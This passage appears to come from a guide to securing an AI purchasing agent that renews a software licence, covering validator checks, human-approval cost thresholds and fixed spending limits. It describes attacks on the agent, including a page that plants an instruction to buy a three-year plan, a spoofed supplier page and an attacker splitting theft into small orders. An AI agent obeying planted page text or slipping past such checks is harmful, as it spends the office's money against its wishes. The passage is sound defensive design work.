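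The price could still change in the few seconds between this check and the payment. To guard against that, the office can send a purchase order with the price written on it, or pay with a virtual card that has a spending limit of the approved total plus tax. If the connection fails during payment, the program looks for the order in the account before trying again, so that it doesn't pay twice.

### How the process handles bad evidence

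| What goes wrong | Validator's finding | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns a copy from last week, with a price of $49 | The copy supports the price but is too old | No permission; the collector requests a fresh copy, which lists $59, and the manager hears that the price is over the limit |
| The only evidence is a cropped screenshot with the price but no footnote | Cannot tell whether a minimum order applies | No permission; the collector captures the whole page, and the footnote requires 50 licences, so the offer doesn't apply to this office |
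| The site returns a bot check on both visits | Cannot tell | No permission; after one more attempt, the case goes to the manager with the renewal date |
| The supplier raises the price ten minutes after approval | All tests passed | The order form lists $59, so the payment program cancels the permission |
| The page tells agents to buy a three-year plan | The reader has no field for the instruction | The instruction has no effect, and the tests continue with the price |
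| An advertiser's page imitates the supplier and lists $45 | The domain is wrong | No permission; the order form would also have exposed the false price |

If a bot check blocks every visit, the manager may decide to renew after phoning the supplier. The manager should record that decision as a person's approval rather than change the validator's verdict to a pass. Abstentions can be common, as the tests of VeriCUA showed, so the office has to start early enough for someone to deal with them before the contract ends.

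The mandate is a weak point in the process. If the manager enters the wrong account number, every later check will confirm the wrong supplier. Having a second person read the mandate is worthwhile, since one mandate may govern many renewals.

After the payment, the office should also keep the evidence record, the verdicts and the permission. In its security advice to companies that use agents, OpenAI recommends controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, and actions that people can audit afterwards. An audit can show whether a bad renewal came from a wrong reading, a missed condition or a badly written rule.

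### Matching the checks to the possible harm

Checks should be stricter when an action could cause a greater loss or would be harder to undo. Six tests and a signed permission would be excessive for adding an item to a shopping basket.

| Action | Result of a mistake | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a public page | Nothing changes | A browser without logins or private data |
| Drafting an order | Someone deletes the draft | A program confirms that the agent hasn't submitted it |
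| Placing an order with a full refund | Some staff time | Validator and approval rule, with random audits |
| Signing a contract that can't be cancelled | Thousands of dollars | The same, and a person whenever the expected loss justifies it |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Payments go to a stranger | Two people, and a call to a phone number already on file |

The office can decide whether a person should review a claim by comparing the review's cost with the loss it would prevent on average. Let p be the probability that the claim is wrong after all the automatic checks, L the loss if the office acts on a wrong claim, r the cost of a review, and d the share of wrong claims that the reviewer catches. The review is worth its cost when p × d × L is greater than r.

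Suppose mistakenly renewing at $59 instead of $49 costs the office an extra $3,000 over the year. A ten-minute review costs $10, and the reviewer catches 70% of errors. The review pays for itself if the probability of a mistake, p, is more than 10 / (0.7 × 3,000), or about 0.5%. If the office could cancel the contract for a full refund, a mistake might cost only $50 in staff time, and the threshold would rise to about 29%.

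In the first section's example, 5% of the accepted claims were unsupported with the weaker collector and about 0.7% with the better one. Both rates are above the 0.5% threshold for the contract that can't be cancelled, so a person should check that contract. They are also far below the 29% threshold for the refundable contract, which doesn't need a person's check. The thresholds depend on the office's own estimates, but a large difference in how easily an action can be undone often matters more than a modest improvement in the validator.

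After an abstention, the office also has to consider the cost of doing nothing. Suppose p is 40% and missing a sound renewal would cost $1,000. On average, renewing costs $1,200 (0.4 × $3,000) and refusing costs $600 (0.6 × $1,000). If the reviewer passes every sound renewal, a review costs $10 plus an average of $360 for the errors the reviewer misses (0.3 × 0.4 × $3,000). The total is $370, so asking a person is the cheapest choice.

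### How often should an agent ask for confirmation?

Meta's hypothetical travel assistant asks the user to confirm every action, such as making a reservation or paying a deposit. CaMeL asks only when a rule doesn't already permit the action. Asking every time may not be safer, because Willison expects users to learn to click "OK" as quickly as possible, and the previous section described how often people approve requests and how rarely they open a source. The office's approval rule doesn't send routine renewals to the manager, who then has more time for the unusual ones.

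The approval program, not the collector, should ask for confirmation, because a collector that has read a hostile page might describe the purchase misleadingly. For the renewal, the program should show the manager the supplier, quantity, total and cancellation terms, and explain which test failed, because a question like "Allow the agent to continue?" gives the manager nothing to check.

Willison is also nervous about approving low-risk actions automatically, because attackers look for the cases that a statistical estimate gets wrong. The expected-cost rule has this weakness because it treats p as a stable error rate, but an attacker who finds a page that passes every test can reuse it. A validator that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for honest mistakes and still fail against someone who searches for the other 1%.

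The office therefore needs fixed limits that don't depend on p. The payment program can pay only suppliers on an existing list, and it stops when the month's automatic purchases reach a set total. Without the monthly limit, an attacker could take the money through many small orders, each below the review threshold.
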